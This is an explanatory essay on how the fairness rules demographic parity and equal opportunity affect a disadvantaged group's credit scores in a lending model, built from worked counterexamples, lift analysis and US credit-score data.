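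If the bank's profit-maximising rate for group B is below β̄, there is no lower limit on group A's share, because demographic parity can't push group A's rate above the one the bank would choose for group B, as in the smoother case above. The proof for equal opportunity has the same structure, using G to convert group A's rates into group B's. In the table, equal opportunity helps group A at any share below 7/12.

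Corollary 3.3 covers the harm from demographic parity. Suppose that group A's average score would fall if the bank lent to it at group B's profit-maximising rate. Then there is always some cut-off share below which demographic parity causes active harm. A similar cut-off exists for relative harm, with β̄ in place of the harm threshold. (In the example both cut-offs are 1/6, because the marginal scores are the same at the two rates.)

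Equal opportunity can also cause active harm, by Corollary 3.4, but only if group B's true positive rate under profit maximisation is higher than group A's true positive rate at its harm threshold. In the example, these rates are 75% and about 82%, so equal opportunity can't cause active harm however small group A is.

Changing group B alone is enough to reverse this, even if group A's scores and chances of repaying stay the same. Suppose that 80 of group B's 100 members have a score of 740, ten have 580 and ten have 500. A profit-maximising bank now reaches 72 of the 76 people in group B who would repay, or about 95%, and the condition holds. The cut-off share for active harm under equal opportunity is about 11%. If group A makes up a tenth of the customers, the bank chooses a true positive rate of 90%, which requires lending to 60% of group A, and the group's average score falls by 9 points.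 Demographic parity is worse, with a selection rate of 80% and a fall of 34.5 points.

### What the cut-off depends on

The effect of demographic parity depends on group A's share of the particular institution's customers. If two banks have the same lending terms and score distributions, but group A makes up 10% of customers at the first and 30% at the second, demographic parity lowers the group's average score by 9 points at the first and raises it by 7.5 at the second. At the second bank, it also lowers group B's selection rate from 60% to 40% and its average gain from 31.5 points to 21. A regulator who applied one rule to the whole market could therefore help group A at some lenders and hurt it at others, with the worst results at lenders where the group is a small minority.

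A bank that loses more on each default is less willing to make the extra loans that harm group A. If a default cost the bank 6 units instead of 4, it would still lend only at a score of 740 with no fairness rule. But its return on a loan would be +0.3 at 740 and −3.9 at 580, and the cut-off share would fall from 1/6 to 1/14. With group A making up a tenth of the customers, the bank would stop at a selection rate of 40% under demographic parity, and the group's average would rise by 7.5 points.

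The harm in the original example also depends on the assumption that the bank chooses the lending rate the two groups share. Lending to either 40% or 60% of each group satisfies demographic parity, and 40% is the best rate for group A. At 40%, the bank would make 170 units per thousand customers instead of 210. Group B would also be worse off, because a third of its borrowers, each with a 90% chance of repaying, would no longer get a loan.

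## How the shape of the score distributions decides which rule selects more

If the bank in the invented example lends to 40% of each group, it lends to 75% of the people in group A who would repay but only 50% of those in group B. Group B has the lower true positive rate despite its better scores, because a true positive rate depends on how the people selected compare with the rest of their own group.

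### Lift

Lift is the success rate among those selected divided by the success rate of the whole group. When the bank lends to 40% of group A, 75% of the borrowers repay, against 40% of the group overall, so the lift is 1.875. In group B the figures are 90% and 72%, and the lift is 1.25. Multiplying the selection rate by the success rate among those selected gives the successes the bank reaches, as a fraction of the group. Dividing that by the group's overall success rate gives

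true positive rate = selection rate × lift

Equal opportunity therefore requires β_A × lift_A = β_B × lift_B, so group A has a higher selection rate than group B exactly when its lift is lower. In the example, group A's lift is higher over most of the range, so a selection rate of 40% in group A matches 60% in group B. Near the top of the range, group A's lift is lower, and a rate of 90% in group A (lift 1.08) matches 87% in group B (lift 1.12).

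The true positive rate at a selection rate of 40% is the share of the group's successes that come from its top 40% of scorers. Economists use a similar measure when they report the share of income that goes to the top tenth. If everyone in a group has the same chance of success, the top 40% account for 40% of the successes and the lift is 1. The lift rises as the chances become more unequal, up to a limit of 1 divided by the group's success rate, which it reaches when everyone selected succeeds. That limit is 2.5 for group A and about 1.39 for group B, because a group with a lower success rate can reach a higher lift.

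*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) treats this as a general weakness of rules that equalise error rates. Error rates average over people far from the cut-off, so they reflect the shape of a group's distribution as well as the standard the institution applies to that group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The two rules can conflict on real data. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models on 45,222 American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and limited the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. With a moderate limit, a logistic regression still selected men more often, but the gap fell from 18.5 to 9.1 percentage points. Its true positive rate, which had been 17.3 points higher for men, became 3.0 points higher for women. For a small neural network, the true positive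 rate changed from 8.7 points higher for men to 8.7 points higher for women. These figures are averages over three runs, and the logistic regression's final 3.0-point gap is within the variation between runs. Women had the lower selection rate and the higher true positive rate, so their lift must have been higher. Equal opportunity would have allowed a sizeable gap in selection rates in men's favour.

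Rivas and Frank also prove that equal selection rates are compatible with any gap in true positive rates, even when the groups succeed equally often. In the extreme case, a classifier selects only successes in one group and only failures in the other. A bank that lends to the highest scorers first can't produce this case, because its lift never falls below 1.

### Lift does not fix the final rates

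Lift determines which pairs of selection rates satisfy equal opportunity, but the bank chooses among those pairs, and the rates it chooses may differ greatly between the two rules. In the invented example, suppose group A makes up 55% of the customers. Under demographic parity, the bank complies by lending less to group B, so that it lends to 10% of each group. Under equal opportunity, it lends to 40% of group A and 60% of group B. Equal opportunity therefore selects four times as many members of group A, even though group A's higher lift at these rates would suggest that it selects fewer.

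This complication disappears if the number of selections is fixed. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) studies institutions such as universities, which have a set number of places and can admit more of one group only by admitting fewer of the other. It points out that even a bank has limited funds in any one period. With a fixed total, demographic parity gives both groups the overall selection rate. If group A's lift is higher than group B's at that rate, its true positive rate is too high for equal opportunity, and the institution has to move places from A to B. If A's lift is lower, it has to move places from B to A. Comparing the two lifts at that single rate is therefore enough to show which rule selects more of group A. If the bank in the example had exactly 580 loans for 1,000 customers, 100 of them in group A, it would lend to 58% of group A under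 demographic parity and 40% under equal opportunity.

### The same shape, shifted down

Suppose that group A's score distribution has exactly the same shape as group B's but sits lower on the scale, and that the success probability rises linearly with the score. The top β of each group then beats its own group's average by the same amount, d(β), measured in success probability. Write ρ̄ for the group's average success probability. The success rate among those selected is ρ̄ + d(β), so

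true positive rate = β (ρ̄ + d(β)) / ρ̄ = β + β d(β) / ρ̄

The term β d(β) is the same for both groups, but it is divided by ρ̄, which is smaller for group A. Group A therefore has a higher true positive rate at every selection rate between 0 and 100%.

For example, suppose success probabilities are spread evenly from 10% to 70% in group A and from 30% to 90% in group B. If the bank selects the top 50% of each group, the true positive rate is 68.75% in group A and 62.5% in group B. To match group B's rate, the bank needs to select only 44% of group A.

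Liu and colleagues use this case for their Corollary 3.5, which gives conditions under which equal opportunity is the safer rule for group A. Take some selection rate β, and assume that:

- the two score distributions are identical except for a shift, with group A's average lower;
- the success probability is linear in the score;
- β is larger than the fraction of group A with above-average scores for the group;
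- β lies between the bank's profit-maximising rates for groups A and B. (The proof takes this from the earlier results on harm, along with the condition that the bank's return per expected repayer rises with the score.)

Then, over some range of group A's population share, demographic parity raises the group's selection rate above β while equal opportunity keeps it below. If β is the harm threshold, demographic parity lowers group A's average score throughout that range and equal opportunity raises it. Under these conditions, equal opportunity raises group A's average score whenever demographic parity does.

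The condition about above-average scores concerns where the bank stops. Once β is that large, the marginal borrower in each group falls below the group's average success probability. The shortfall is the same in both groups, but it is a larger fraction of group A's lower average. An extra loan therefore raises the true positive rate proportionally less in group A than in group B. Under equal opportunity, the bank must make more of these loss-making loans to group A for each increase in the true positive rate, so it stops sooner than under demographic parity.

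If the marginal borrowers are more likely than average to repay, the bank can lend to more of group A under equal opportunity than under demographic parity. For example, if the probabilities are evenly spread as above, the bank earns its usual returns, and group A makes up 52% of the customers, the bank would lend to nobody under demographic parity but to about 0.6% of group A under equal opportunity.

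Liu and colleagues consider the condition reasonable when β is the harm threshold. It then means that the bank could lend to everyone in group A with an above-average score and still raise the group's average. With the earlier values for score changes, this requires more than two-thirds of those borrowers to repay. Three-quarters would repay in the invented table, but only 55% would in the evenly spread example, so the corollary can't be applied to that group's harm threshold. The corollary is therefore less reassuring for groups with very low success rates, where the danger of lending too much is greatest.

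This result also depends on the success probability rising linearly with the score. If each extra point instead raised the probability by the same percentage, shifting a group's scores down would multiply every member's chance of success by the same factor and leave the group's lift unchanged. The two groups would then have equal true positive rates at every common selection rate, and the two fairness rules would be identical. A shift in scores makes equal opportunity the more cautious rule only if it also makes the chances of success in group A more unequal relative to their average.

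### Success concentrated at the top of group A

Equal opportunity can be so cautious that it selects fewer people from group A than a bank with no fairness rule would. This is Liu and colleagues' Corollary 3.6. It applies when profit maximisation selects a smaller fraction of group A than of group B but a larger fraction of the people in A who would succeed. The corollary then orders group A's selection rates:

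equal opportunity < profit maximisation < demographic parity

This happens when some members of group A are excellent candidates and the rest have almost no chance of success. The bank can select the excellent ones and reject few people who would have succeeded. If group B has many middling candidates, the bank rejects some there who would have succeeded. By the standard of equal opportunity, the bank then treats group B worse.

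Liu and colleagues give a small example, their Example C.1, with scores from 1 to 6 and a success probability proportional to the score. In one version of it, 80% of group A have a score of 5 and 20% have a score of 1. In group B, 90% have a score of 5 and 10% have a score of 3. Let the institution's return be the score minus 4, so that it gains 1 on a person with a score of 5, loses 1 on a score of 3 and loses 3 on a score of 1. With no fairness rule it selects everyone with a score of 5, and the true positive rates are

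group A: (0.8 × 5) / (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.952

group B: (0.9 × 5) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.9375

To comply with equal opportunity, the institution can turn away some people in group A who score 5, until that group's true positive rate also falls to 0.9375. This lowers group A's selection rate from 80% to 78.75%. Everyone it turns away has the same score as the people it still selects.

The institution could instead select some people with a score of 3 in group B. It loses 1.6 units per member of group B by raising that group's true positive rate slightly this way, and 0.84 per member of group A by lowering group A's by the same amount (both per unit of true positive rate). It therefore loses less by cutting back on group A only while group A's share of the population is below 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.84), or about 0.66. Above that, the institution leaves group A at 80% and raises group B to 92.4%.

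| Group A's share of the population | Rates under demographic parity (A, B) | Rates under equal opportunity (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 90%, 90% | 78.75%, 90% |
| 0.25 to 0.66 | 80%, 80% | 78.75%, 90% |
| Above 0.66 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 92.4% |

Both of the corollary's strict inequalities can become equalities when scores are discrete. The proof works for smooth distributions because the institution then loses almost nothing by dropping the last person selected under profit maximisation. Here, dropping the last person selected in group A would lose a full unit.

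In this example, demographic parity serves group A better than equal opportunity when the group's share is between 0.25 and 0.66. Under the caution assumption, people with a score of 5 gain from selection, and equal opportunity takes that gain away from some of them while demographic parity leaves group A as it was. When the share is below 0.25, demographic parity leads the institution to select half of the people with a score of 1, or 10% of the group. If selection harms each of them by more than an eighth of what a person with a score of 5 gains, demographic parity does more damage than equal opportunity.

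The loss can be much larger than 1.25 percentage points. Suppose 30% of group A have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and the rest have a 1% chance, while 40% of group B have a 90% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. With the bank's usual returns and group A in the minority, equal opportunity cuts the share of group A that gets loans from 30% to about 14%.

### A tightly bunched group A

Now suppose that everyone in group A has a 50% chance of repaying. In group B, half have a 90% chance and half have a 60% chance. A bank with no fairness rule lends to the better half of group B and nobody in group A. Those loans reach 60% of group B's would-be repayers, because 45 of every 75 are in the better half. Group A's lift is 1 at every selection rate, so to reach 60% of its repayers, as equal opportunity requires, the bank has to lend to 60% of the group, whereas demographic parity requires only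 50%.

Equal opportunity leads to more lending here as long as group A makes up less than about 22% of the customers. Between 22% and 25%, the bank still lends to half of each group under demographic parity, but it lends to nobody under equal opportunity because the loans to group A have become too expensive. Above 25%, it lends to nobody under either rule.

The rule that gives a group more loans isn't always better for that group. With the score changes given earlier, a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average, so the additional loans under equal opportunity make group A worse off. If everyone in group A had a 70% chance instead, each additional loan would raise the group's average score. The same kind of bunching can therefore favour either rule, depending on whether the group is above or below the borrower's break-even point.

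### Why a lead at every score does not settle the ranking

In the bunched example, every member of group B scores higher than anyone in group A. This is an extreme case of the stricter meaning of disadvantage described at the start, that a larger share of group B scores above every cut-off. Liu and colleagues call that condition "CDF domination", after the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a group at or below each score. The condition also holds in Example C.1. Yet at the rates the institution would choose when group A is small, equal opportunity selects more members of group A than demographic parity does in the bunched example and fewer in Example C.1.

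Under CDF domination, the marginal score in group A is no higher than in group B at any common selection rate, so the bank's return on the marginal loan is no higher either. A profit-maximising bank will therefore not select a larger fraction of group A than of group B. Lift, however, depends only on how group A's members compare with each other. If every group A member's chance of success were halved, group B's lead would grow, but group A's true positive rate at each selection rate would stay the same.

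A regulator therefore cannot tell from average scores alone which rule would select more of the disadvantaged group. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, found that Black adults have significantly lower credit scores than other groups by the age of 25, and that the difference persists throughout adulthood. This shows a disadvantage, but the unequal group and the bunched group above would both have low averages. As Liu and colleagues note, comparing the rules requires both groups' full score distributions, because the transfer function depends on them.

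### When a score predicts less well for one group

Sometimes the same score corresponds to a different chance of repaying in each group. Liu and colleagues point out that adjusting the scores can correct this. But adjustment can't fix a score that is worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in group A. The best estimate for each person in that group is then closer to the group's average, so the group looks more tightly bunched than it really is.

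*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows this with records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It combines low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into pools and gives each person the average risk of their pool. The estimates remain correct on average, but they cluster around the group's mean, so fewer people are above a fixed cut-off for detention.

The same operation on the invented lending table has a large effect. Suppose the bank can no longer distinguish the 30 people in group A who score 660 from the 20 who score 580. It sees 50 people, each with a 54% chance of repaying. Nobody's behaviour has changed, and group A still makes up a tenth of the customers.

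| Policy | Rate for A, original scores | Change in A's average | Rate for A, pooled scores | Change in A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 10% | +5.25 | 10% | +5.25 |
| Equal opportunity | 40% | +7.5 | 48.9% | −5.8 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | −9 | 60% | −9 |

Under equal opportunity, the bank still has to lend to 30 of the 40 people who would repay. That took 40 loans with the original scores, but now it takes about 49, because the additional borrowers come from a pool where almost half default. Demographic parity gives the same result as before only because the bank already lent to everyone in that pool.

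*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves that if two groups differ only in how noisy the selection is, and the institution selects the same fraction of each, the people selected from the noisier group are worth less on average. When worth is measured as the chance of success, the noisier group has lower lift, so equal opportunity requires a higher selection rate for that group.

How noise affects profit maximisation depends on whether the institution corrects for it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) compares groups with the same distribution of true quality. If the institution applies one cut-off to raw scores, above the average, it selects more people from the noisier group, because noise pushes more of them over the bar, and their average quality is lower. If it corrects for the noise by moving each estimate towards the average, it selects too few people from the noisier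 group at a high bar. So a group can end up disadvantaged, in the sense that a profit-maximising bank selects fewer of its members, even if it is just as creditworthy as the other group. (This differs from systematic underestimation, where the errors all go in one direction.)

There is good evidence that American credit scores have this problem. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit reports to mortgage and demographic records. They measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a worse score than one who didn't. Accuracy was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. In their model of lenders' decisions, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants.

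These findings complicate the argument by Hardt and his colleagues that equal opportunity puts the cost of poor prediction on the company. In the pooled example, the bank does bear a cost, losing about 51 units per 100 members of group A on its loans below a score of 740, up from 15. But the group's average score falls as well, and the bank may have no quick way to improve its predictions. Blattner and Nelson found that training a separate model for each group, or giving minority applicants more weight in training, barely narrowed the gap in accuracy. About half of the gap came from differences in the credit files, such as short histories and few past loans, which a better algorithm can't fix.

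## Two settings in which the ranking reverses, worked in numbers

Of the three small populations below, equal opportunity is better for group A in one, demographic parity is better in another, and the two rules do equally well in the last. All three populations are invented for this comparison.

The terms are the same as before: the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, and the borrower's score rises by 75 points or falls by 150. Group A makes up 10% of the customers, so for every thousand customers there are 100 in group A and 900 in group B. The populations use five success probabilities between them:

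| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected return per loan | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.75 | +63.75 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| 60% | −1 | −15 |
| 30% | −2.5 | −82.5 |
| 5% | −3.75 | −138.75 |

With no fairness rule, the bank lends only to people with a 95% chance of repaying. They make up 40% of group A in every case, so profit maximisation raises the group's average score by 0.4 × 63.75 = 25.5 points.

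With so few scores, the bank's choice under a rule is easy to find. As the bank lends more to both groups, its profit changes at a constant rate until one group runs out of people at its marginal score. The most profitable policy is therefore at one of these points, and we need to check only two or three of them in the cases below.

### Case 1: demographic parity harms group A

In group A, 40% of people have a 95% chance of repaying and 60% have a 5% chance. In group B, 80% have a 95% chance and 20% have a 60% chance. With no fairness rule, the bank makes 40 loans to group A and 720 to group B, and earns 570 units.

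Under demographic parity, the bank can cut group B's selection rate to 40% or raise group A's to 80%. Cutting group B's means refusing 360 good loans and giving up 270 units. Raising group A's means making 40 loans to people who will almost certainly default, at a cost of 150 units. The bank chooses the second option because it is cheaper, and group A's average changes by

0.4 × 63.75 − 0.4 × 138.75 = 25.5 − 55.5 = −30 points

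For equal opportunity, we need to count the people who would repay. Group A has 41 per hundred members (38 with a high chance and 3 with a low one), and the bank already reaches 38 of them, or 92.7%. Group B has 88 per hundred, and the bank reaches 76, or 86.4%. The true positive rate is higher in group A, so the bank must lower group A's or raise group B's. Raising group B's would take about 83 loans that lose 1 unit each. Lowering group A's costs only 2 units, because the bank simply refuses a few of its good applicants there. Group A's selection rate falls from 40% to 37.3%, and its average changes by

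0.3727 × 63.75 = +23.8 points

Equal opportunity is better for group A by almost 54 points. It is still slightly worse than having no rule, as Corollary 3.6 describes.

A rule meant to protect group A leads the bank to refuse some of that group's best applicants. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of result "levelling down". The rule requires the two rates to match but doesn't set their level, so an institution that wants to give up as little accuracy as possible will often do best by worsening the rate of the group that is ahead. Here, group A has the higher true positive rate. Valdrighi and colleagues define the disadvantaged group as the one that bears more of the harm counted by the fairness measure before any weight is put on fairness. If that harm is the refusal of people who would have repaid, group B is the disadvantaged one, because the bank refuses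 12 such people per hundred in group B and only 3 per hundred in group A.

The fall of 30 points under demographic parity comes from 40 loans that the borrowers would have been better off without, which summaries of the 2018 paper sometimes miss. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) says that maximising short-term fairness can reduce a disadvantaged group's welfare by denying it opportunities. That describes the loss of 1.7 points under equal opportunity, relative to profit maximisation, but not the fall under demographic parity.

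### Case 2: equal opportunity harms group A

In group A, 40% of members again have a 95% chance of repaying, but the other 60% now have a 30% chance. In group B, two-thirds have a 95% chance and one-third have a 30% chance. With no rule, the bank makes 40 loans to group A and 600 to group B, and earns 480 units.

To meet demographic parity, the bank can refuse 240 good loans to group B, which costs 180 units, or make 26.7 more loans to group A, which costs 66.7. It makes the loans. Group A's selection rate rises to 66.7%, and its average changes by

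25.5 − 0.2667 × 82.5 = 25.5 − 22 = +3.5 points

Under equal opportunity, the bank now has to reach many more of group A's repayers. There are 56 per hundred members, and its 40 loans reach 38 of them, or 67.9%. In group B it reaches 86.4%, exactly as in Case 1. To match that in group A, it needs another 10.4 repayers, and because only three in ten of the remaining applicants would repay, finding them takes 34.5 loans. These cost 86.4 units. The alternative is to lower group B's true positive rate to 67.9% by refusing about 129 good loans, which costs 96.4 units. The bank chooses to lend more to group A, whose selection rate reaches 74.5%, and the group's average changes by

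25.5 − 0.3455 × 82.5 = 25.5 − 28.5 = −3.0 points

Group A's harm threshold is 70.9%. Demographic parity leaves the selection rate just below it and equal opportunity pushes it just above.

The two cases differ mainly in which members of group A a profit-maximising bank would refuse. In Case 1, they include only 3 of the group's 41 repayers, so the bank can refuse them and still have a high true positive rate. In Case 2, they include 18 of 56 repayers. The people refused in Case 2 are better borrowers than those refused in Case 1, but a loan still lowers their scores on average, and equal opportunity gives loans to more of them than demographic parity does. At the parity rate, group A's lift is higher than group B's in Case 1 and lower in Case 2.

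The ranking also depends on group B. If we keep Case 2's group A but use Case 1's group B, equal opportunity still lowers group A's average by 3 points, but demographic parity now lowers it by 7.5, because the common selection rate is 80%. Equal opportunity is then the less harmful rule for group A.

### Doubling group A's share

Now suppose that group A makes up 20% of the customers in Case 2, or 200 people for every 800 in group B, and everything else stays the same. Meeting equal opportunity by lending more to group A would now take 69 losing loans and cost 172.7 units, while refusing good loans to group B would cost only 85.7. The bank therefore keeps its lending to group A unchanged and cuts group B's selection rate from 66.7% to 52.4%. Group A's average rises by 25.5 points, the same as with no rule.

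Demographic parity still gives +3.5. Under that rule, lending more to group A costs the bank 133.3 units and cutting group B's rate to 40% would cost 160, so the bank still prefers to lend more to group A. The ranking has reversed even though neither group's scores have changed.

Refusing group B becomes the cheaper option at a smaller share under equal opportunity than under demographic parity, for two reasons. Equal opportunity requires more loss-making loans to group A (34.5 per hundred members instead of 26.7), and it can be met with fewer refusals in group B (14.3 per hundred instead of 26.7).

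The same change flips the ranking in Case 1, though less dramatically. With group A at 20%, the bank meets demographic parity by cutting group B's selection rate to 40%, and group A gets its full 25.5 points. Equal opportunity still gives 23.8. The results for every share are:

| | Group A's share of customers | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Below 16.7% | −30 | +23.8 |
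| | 16.7% to 81.9% | +25.5 | +23.8 |
| | Above 81.9% | +25.5 | +25.5 |
| Case 2 | Below 11.0% | +3.5 | −3.0 |
| | 11.0% to 23.1% | +3.5 | +25.5 |
| | Above 23.1% | +25.5 | +25.5 |

Group sizes can have a similar effect under other rules. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) studies a rule that equalises the success rate of the people selected across groups. Two of its example populations differ only in that the groups are equal in size in the first, while one is a tenth the size of the other in the second. Moving the larger group's threshold causes a much greater loss in the second population.

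I would be careful about calling the result at 20% a success for equal opportunity, because group A gains nothing from the rule. The bank complies by refusing about a fifth of the good borrowers in group B, whose average gain falls from 42.5 points to 33.4. A regulator who looked only at group A's average would see a rise of 25.5 points and might wrongly attribute it to the rule.

The flip also depends on the bank being free to comply by lending less to one group. If a regulator forbade it to lower either group's selection rate below the profit-maximising level, the bank would comply with as few additional loans as possible, because every loan beyond that level loses money in both groups. Whatever the group sizes, demographic parity would then give +3.5 and equal opportunity −3.0 in Case 2. In Case 1, demographic parity would give −30 and equal opportunity +25.5. Group A's share matters in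 this model only because the bank can choose between lending more to one group and lending less to the other.

### Case 3: both rules help equally

In Cases 1 and 2, no rule could have improved on profit maximisation for group A, because nobody in the group had a chance of repaying between the borrower's break-even point of 67% and the bank's of 80%. Every additional loan therefore lowered the average. Case 3 adds such people to group A, where 40% now have a 95% chance of repaying, 30% have a 75% chance and 30% have a 30% chance. In group B, 70% have a 95% chance and 30% have a 30% chance.

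Under demographic parity, the bank lends to 70% of each group. The 30 additional loans to group A all go to people with a 75% chance of repaying, and they cost the bank only 7.5 units. Group A's average changes by

25.5 + 0.3 × 18.75 = +31.1 points

Equal opportunity narrowly gives the same result. With 70 loans, the bank reaches 60.5 of the 69.5 people in group A who would repay, or 87.1%. In group B it reaches 88.1%. It can close this gap by making two or three more loans to people in group A with a 30% chance of repaying, or by refusing about seven good borrowers in group B. Refusing them is cheaper by less than half a unit, so group A's selection rate stays at 70% and its average again rises by 31.1 points.

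The exact tie is a coincidence of the numbers. If group A's share were below 9.3%, the bank would make those last loans under equal opportunity, and the group's gain would be 29.2 points instead of 31.1. But the improvement over profit maximisation holds for a range of numbers. With group A at 10%, both rules produce it whenever the proportion of group B with a 95% chance of repaying is between 40% and about 77%.

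### What the counterexamples prove

Case 2 disproves the claim that group A is always at least as well off under equal opportunity as under demographic parity, and Case 1 disproves the reverse claim. One counterexample is enough to disprove each claim, however unusual it is. Either case alone would disprove both claims, because its ranking changes with group A's share.

Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion: "There cannot be one general rule" for all settings. They report finding both kinds of reversal but prove conditions only for the kind in Case 1, where demographic parity causes harm and equal opportunity causes improvement. Corollary 3.4 covers active harm from equal opportunity, but not the effect of demographic parity in the same setting. The shorter 2019 version of the paper also includes a proposition for only one kind.

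Their Example C.1 disproves the claim that equal opportunity is always at least as good, but only by showing a relative harm. Case 2 shows a stronger reversal, in which equal opportunity lowers the group's average score and demographic parity raises it.

Anyone can work out the ranking from both score distributions, the group shares, the bank's return u and the borrower's score change Δ, as in the three cases above.

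The counterexamples show that a rule chosen on principle, without these figures, can't be expected to be better for group A in every setting. A ranking can still hold under stated conditions, as in Corollary 3.5. That corollary doesn't apply to either case here because group A's distribution isn't a shifted copy of group B's in either one.

Adopting a fairness rule can also be worse than having none. With group A at 10%, both rules in Cases 1 and 2 leave group A worse off on average than profit maximisation does, while group B's loans don't change and the bank earns less. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) proved more generally that tightening a parity constraint can lower the welfare of both groups. Always preferring the "more fair" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, which holds that a change that benefits everyone should count as an improvement.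 Case 3 shows that a fairness rule doesn't always have this effect.

### How special the cases are

A valid counterexample can still be too contrived to matter in practice. One way to check is to vary one figure at a time and see how far it can move before the result changes. In the table below, a case "holds" if the rule that originally lowered group A's average still lowers it and the rule that raised it still raises it. For the bank's loss, the table includes only values above 2, where the bank is more cautious than the borrowers need to be.

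| Figure varied | Value used | Case 1 holds for | Case 2 holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's share of customers | 10% | Below 16.7% | Below 11.0% |
| Proportion of group B with a 95% chance | 80% (Case 1), 66.7% (Case 2) | Above 58.4% | 63.1% to 70.9% |
| Points lost on a default | 150 | 75 to 1,425 | 139 to 167 |
| Bank's loss on a default | 4 | Up to 6.1 | Up to 4.3 |

Case 1 is robust. The upper limit on the points lost, for example, is more than twice the width of the whole credit score scale. Case 2 is much more delicate. The result disappears if Group A's share is slightly higher or a default is slightly less damaging to the borrower. All the figures can still move a little without changing the result, but it took some searching to find numbers that work.

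Case 2 is that delicate largely because we required one rule's result to be positive and the other's negative. If we require only that demographic parity be better for group A than equal opportunity, Case 2 holds for any default penalty above about 32 points, and whenever more than 55% of group B have a 95% chance of repaying. The limits on group A's share and the bank's loss stay the same, because beyond them the bank complies with equal opportunity by refusing group B.

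We can't tell from these ranges how often each ranking occurs among real lenders, because they come from two invented populations. Counting more invented examples wouldn't help, since the count would depend on which examples we chose to invent. Many kinds are easy to build. Liu and colleagues observe that under the right conditions a fairness rule can put group A almost anywhere on its outcome curve, because the bank's returns and the borrowers' score changes needn't match. The sharp jumps in the table of shares are also artificial, and occur because everyone in a group has one of only two chances of repaying. With a finer range of scores, the bank would adjust both groups' selection rates gradually as group A's share changed.

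But small differences in inputs such as the group share can matter in practice. Liu and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues ran simulations on the same credit data, comparing Black and white borrowers. Liu and colleagues set the Black share of the population at 18%, based on national demographic figures, while Valdrighi and colleagues used the 12% found in the data. In Case 1, those shares fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Demographic parity lowers group A's average by 30 points at a 12% share and raises it by 25.5 points at 18%.

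The assumption about what a default does to the borrower can matter even more. In Palit and colleagues' model, a borrower who repays gains wealth and one who defaults loses none. If we likewise remove the score penalty for defaulting, a group's gain is simply 75 points times the fraction of its members who get a loan and repay it. The results with group A at 10% become:

| | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
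|---|---|---|
| Case 1, default costs 150 points | −30 | +23.8 |
| Case 1, default costs nothing | +30 | +26.6 |
| Case 2, default costs 150 points | +3.5 | −3.0 |
| Case 2, default costs nothing | +34.5 | +36.3 |

Both rankings reverse, although the bank makes the same loans as before. With no penalty for defaulting, every loan helps on average, so the rule that selects more of group A is better. Two analysts could therefore agree on the scores, the group sizes and the bank's behaviour, but disagree about which rule is better for the group because they measure the harm of a default differently.

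## The comparison on United States credit scores

Liu and colleagues also ran their model on American credit records, comparing Black borrowers with non-Hispanic white borrowers. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation didn't. When the loss was ten times the gain, none of the three policies lowered that average.

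### The credit records

The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Congress wanted to know how credit scoring affected minorities, which was hard to study because credit records don't include race. The Federal Reserve obtained the June 2003 credit records of 301,536 anonymous people from TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies. The Social Security Administration supplied the race of those who had reported it. A second copy of the records, from December 2004, showed who had fallen seriously behind on a debt in the meantime.

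The score in these records is TransRisk, which TransUnion designed to predict serious trouble on a person's existing accounts, though research papers usually call it a FICO score. The Federal Reserve notes that about a fifth of the people in the sample had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts, so 301,536 is the number of people, not scores.

The Federal Reserve converted the scores to ranks from 1 to 100, with 50 as the median. The average rank was 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people and 25.6 for Black people. The gap ran through the whole range, so the data roughly fit the stricter meaning of disadvantage, in which a smaller share of group A scores above any cut-off. The Federal Reserve also found that about 63% of Black people had at least one serious delinquency, collection account or public record on file, compared with 29% of white people.

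### Two banks and three policies

In the simulation, Black borrowers make up 18% of the bank's customers and white borrowers 82%. Liu and colleagues counted people as defaulting if they were at least 90 days late on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. The score changes are the same as before, so the borrower's break-even point is again two-thirds.

| | Bank loses 4 per default | Bank loses 10 per default |
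|---|---|---|
| Bank's break-even point | 80% | About 91% |
| Profit maximisation | No active harm | No active harm |
| Equal opportunity | No active harm | No active harm |
| Demographic parity | Active harm | No active harm |

With the first bank, equal opportunity changed the Black group's average score by about as much as profit maximisation did. The selection rate under equal opportunity was also much closer to the best rate for the group than the selection rate under demographic parity was.

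The stopping condition for demographic parity explains why the second bank does no harm. If a default costs the bank k times what a repayment earns it, its return on a loan is (1 + k)ρ − k. Putting this into the condition g_A u_A + g_B u_B = 0 gives

g_A ρ_A + g_B ρ_B = k / (1 + k)

where ρ_A and ρ_B are the marginal borrowers' chances of repaying. The right-hand side is the bank's break-even point. The bank therefore keeps lending until the two marginal borrowers, weighted by the size of their groups, have an average chance of repaying equal to its break-even point.

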